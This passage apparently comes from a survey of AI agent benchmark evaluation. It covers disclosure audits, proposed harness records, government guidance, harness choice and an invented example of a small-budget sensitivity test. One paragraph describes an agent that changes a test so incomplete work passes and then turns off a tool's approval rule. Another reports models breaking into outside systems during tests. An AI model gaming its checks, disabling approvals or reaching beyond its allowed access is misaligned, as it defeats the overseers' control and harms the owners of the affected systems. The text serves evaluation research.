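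*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit, covering about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. The audit checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the minimum information needed to repeat the test. This includes the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and the limit on output length, plus the harness, an evaluation plan and the run limits for agent benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one item. The evaluation plan and run limits were missing for every combination that involved an agent benchmark.

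For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published scores. On average, the outside evaluators disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers disclosed none. These figures may understate disclosure, because the audit relies on a database whose entries come from conversion programs, copied leaderboards and volunteers. A setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a PDF could count as missing.

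Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues do not account for chance variation, which may explain some of these differences.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began a smaller audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, when they could not decide which of two SWE-bench Verified scores to cite. The scores were about ten points apart for nominally the same model, and the two reports had used different harnesses. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then rated twelve papers that had introduced benchmarks, giving each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the kinds of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged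 0.38. The four papers on older benchmarks, which have no harness to describe, averaged 0.66.

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models. Seven described the harness in part, and one did not describe it at all. To get full marks, a paper had to identify its container by a digest, a code computed from the container's exact contents, because the usual label, such as "latest", can point to different software a year later.

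The harness item did not pull down the agent papers' average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest it did. By their own scores, the average would be 0.36 without that item. The difference comes from the other items, especially cost. One auditor rated each paper once, and most of the papers are older ones that introduced a benchmark, so recent reports of results may disclose more.

### Proposals for a standard record

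Zhang and colleagues want every agent benchmark result to come with a Harness Card, which describes the harness in seven parts. The table's last column shows how they filled in the card for the full harness in their May experiment.

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computing environment, network access, time and step limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
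| Tools | Tool list, descriptions and error messages | Tools relevant to the task, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | What enters the model's input and what drops out | At most 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five relevant earlier steps |
| Scheduling | Retries, stopping rules and returns to an earlier state | Three tries for a failed call, return to any of the last three saved states |
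| Observability | Logs that others can inspect | Full logs and the last ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on the model's work | Self-checks, output checks, detection of unusual behaviour |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | Mainly a list of permitted tools |

A line such as "SWE-agent, 50 turns" would fill in only a small part of this card. The card's minimum fields do not include the text of the prompt. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's alternative, a file called a manifest, identifies the prompt, run date, tokens and cost. The date matters because a provider can change the model behind a name without announcing it. Neither format has a field for the model that simulates the user, although changing that model has moved an agent's score by 9 points or more.

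People are more likely to keep such records if software writes them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide about 30 lines of code that make SWE-agent, the harness in the Open Library example, save a manifest after each run. They are unsure whether other researchers will adopt it.

A record of the harness made at the start of a run can become outdated if the agent edits the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes an agent that changes a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval rule for that tool. Any one of these steps may not show how much control has been lost. The paper proposes a specification that has eight parts and records changes during the run. It lists the sandbox, which technically limits what the agent can reach, separately from permissions, which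 determine what the agent may do without asking. A single entry for "security" would hide this difference, which matters because an agent can delete important files while staying inside an intact sandbox.

According to Gertler and colleagues, AI laws in the European Union, Colorado and South Korea require documentation that bears on harnesses, but none prescribes a common harness record. For now, evaluators mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

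Some projects collect this information without waiting for a standard. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs evaluations on shared infrastructure, across hundreds of virtual machines, and records the model, harness and benchmark separately. Hardy and colleagues could estimate ranking reliability because the leaderboard had kept results for individual tasks. Yao and colleagues plan to release every *Harness-Bench* run with its configuration, log, outcome and resource use. *Evaluation Cards* is already a working website that combines records from existing databases and shows what is missing. Reuel and colleagues are working to integrate it with Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models, and are in contact with government AI institutes.

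Government guidance is voluntary. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and as covering both language models and agents. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft asks evaluators to write down what they want to measure, report the uncertainty of scores and avoid claims beyond what they tested. In separate advice on cheating, NIST recommends standardising what agents may use and do in each benchmark.

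Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft treats repeated runs too much as an optional expense. The Princeton researchers run each task five times. They also want evaluators to reword instructions, rearrange data and simulate tool failures, because an agent that can handle a failed connection may still fail when a request is rephrased.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, builds on the NIST draft in its *Best Practice* guide of July 2026. The guide tells evaluators to record the model version, provider, prompts, settings and code version, and to keep full logs. It mainly covers tests without tools, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including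 *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu and colleagues, which presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

### One harness, the best harness or several

Evaluators can disclose which harness they used, but they still have to choose one. According to the network's guide, scoring should always be the same for every model. Whether prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the question the evaluator is asking, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly show little about what the model can do.

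Using one harness for all models takes the least work, because each model needs only one setup. It also leaves the least room for manipulation, because no developer can gain by spending longer on the harness. Zhang and colleagues note that the research group Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. A shared harness works well when the models' scores are far apart, as in *ShellBench*, but not when two models are nearly tied.

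Testing each model in its best harness makes sense when the goal is to measure how much a model can do. Someone assessing whether a model could carry out a dangerous task should not miss the ability because of a clumsy tool format. A buyer who can choose any product also cares about the best available pairing of model and harness. But the scores then also depend on the skill and effort of whoever tuned each harness.

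Choosing a harness on the same tasks used for the reported score also lets luck inflate that score. Suppose a developer tries five equally good harnesses on 100 tasks and 7% of outcomes change between reruns. The highest of the five scores will be about 2 points too high on average. Developers can avoid this by choosing the harness on some tasks and reporting the score on others. As a starting point, the network's guide suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, that would leave 146 to 219 tasks for the final score.

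The harness that best helps a model complete tasks may be the wrong one for a safety test. After its models broke into outside systems during tests in July 2026, OpenAI developed an evaluation of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. Gertler and colleagues report that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with a product's harness and system prompt instead of OpenAI's research setup. The result is preliminary and comes from one evaluation by the developer. If it holds up, the research setup is better for estimating what a model might do without safeguards, and the product harness for estimating the risk to customers.

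A crossed design runs every model in every harness. Of the three policies, only this one can show whether the ranking depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two models and two harnesses, with the tasks, limits and grading held constant. The harnesses should differ in something likely to matter, such as error messages or checks on the model's work. They recommend reporting harness variance, model variance and the number of ranking reversals, as well as a measure of the interaction:

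$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{interaction}}$ is the variation in scores that comes from particular pairings of model and harness, and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the unexplained variation. A value near 1 means the pairings account for most of the variation left after the general effects of model and harness. Zhang and colleagues warn that the measure tends to be too high in small grids and that a large value does not necessarily mean a reversal.

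Crossed designs can be fairly inexpensive. The May experiment, with three models, three harnesses and 100 tasks, cost about $216 in model charges, not counting the engineers' time. A harder problem is that results from two harnesses are weak evidence of how models will perform in a third. For a public leaderboard, a sensible compromise is to run all models in one harness and then run the top few in one or two others.

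### A sensitivity test on a small budget

Suppose a company with a website like Open Library wants to choose one of three models, A, B and C, to add features to the site. Its developers write short requests, answer the agent's questions and review the finished code. The agent works in the company's own harness. The claim to test is that one model resolves more requests than the other two under these conditions.

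SWE-Bench Pro can supply the tasks, but its standard run differs from the company's work in four of the five rows below.

| Supplied condition | Standard run | Intended use | Change to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Shell, file editor and submit command in SWE-agent | Similar tools in the company's harness | Switch harness |
| Materials | Repository and installed software | Much the same | None |
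| Instructions and roles | Eight written requirements, nobody to ask | Short request, a developer who answers questions | Move the requirements to a simulated developer |
| Length of the run | 50 turns | About 250 turns | Raise the limit |
| Submissions | One | One revision after a review | Allow one revision |

The third row changes the instructions and a role together, because a short request with nobody to ask would not resemble the company's work. The simulated developer reveals a requirement only when the model asks about it. The task text must still list the function names, because the hidden tests depend on them.

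A first test could use 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2. Strong models resolve nearly all of that set, so the evaluator should favour tasks that models other than A, B and C have failed. Before the test, the evaluator should run a few spare tasks through each setup to catch faults in how the harness connects to the benchmark.

Each model then attempts the 100 tasks twice under the standard conditions. If a share $f$ of the outcomes changes between two identical runs on $N$ tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

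$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

With $f$ at 12% and 100 tasks, the standard deviation is about 3.5 points, so a difference of less than 7 points between single runs could easily be chance. Averaging two runs on each side reduces the standard deviation to about 2.4 points.

Next, the evaluator makes the four changes one at a time, running each of the two leading models, A and B, once per change. The evaluator tracks the gap between their scores. This rough screening can miss moderate effects and conditions that matter only in combination, such as a tight turn limit in a harness that wastes turns. An evaluator who suspects such a combination should test it even if the screening shows no effect.

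The evaluator then tests all three models with the two changes that moved the gap most. Each model attempts the tasks with neither change, with each change alone and with both. The evaluator should run every condition except the baseline twice from scratch for each model, because a change that looked large in the screening probably looked that large partly by chance.

The plan takes 6 baseline runs, 8 screening runs and 18 runs for the rest of the grid, or 3,200 attempts in all. At 40 cents per attempt, about what Liu and Han paid for Claude Opus 5.5, it would cost $1,280 plus the cost of the simulated developer. An evaluator with a quarter of that budget could skip the screening and test two models in two harnesses, running each combination twice, which takes 800 attempts.

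All the numbers in the table and the results statement below are invented.

| Tasks resolved (%), invented | Full text, SWE-agent | Full text, company harness | Short request, SWE-agent | Short request, company harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 | 58 | 52 | 46.5 |
| Model B | 58 | 59 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| Model C | 44 | 45.5 | 36.5 | 38 |

> This example is invented. Three models, A, B and C, attempted 100 of the harder tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, twice in each of four combinations of harness and task text. Under the standard conditions (SWE-agent, full text, 50 turns, one submission), A resolved 64%, B 58% and C 44%. Across the four combinations, A ranged from 46.5% to 64%, B from 53.5% to 59% and C from 36.5% to 45.5%. C came last in every combination. A led B by 6 points under the standard conditions but trailed by 8 in the company's harness with short requests and a simulated developer,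 so the gap changed by 14 points (95% interval for similar tasks: 2 to 26). The interval for B's 8-point lead runs from −1 to 17, so B may not lead on new tasks. About 12% of outcomes changed between identical runs. In single runs, raising the limit to 250 turns or allowing one revision changed the gap between A and B by at most 3 points, which does not rule out a moderate effect. A language model played the developer, and no people took part. Attempts cost 36 cents on average in SWE-agent and 51 cents in the company's harness, for a total of $1,362. The prompts, harness settings and full logs accompany these results.

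With these results, the company could drop C, which trails B by more than 13 points in every column. Using the standard score alone, the company would have favoured A. To choose between A and B, it should use its remaining money to run more tasks under its own conditions. Another 200 tasks, attempted twice by both models, would cost about $408 and narrow the uncertainty in B's lead from 9 points either way to about 5.
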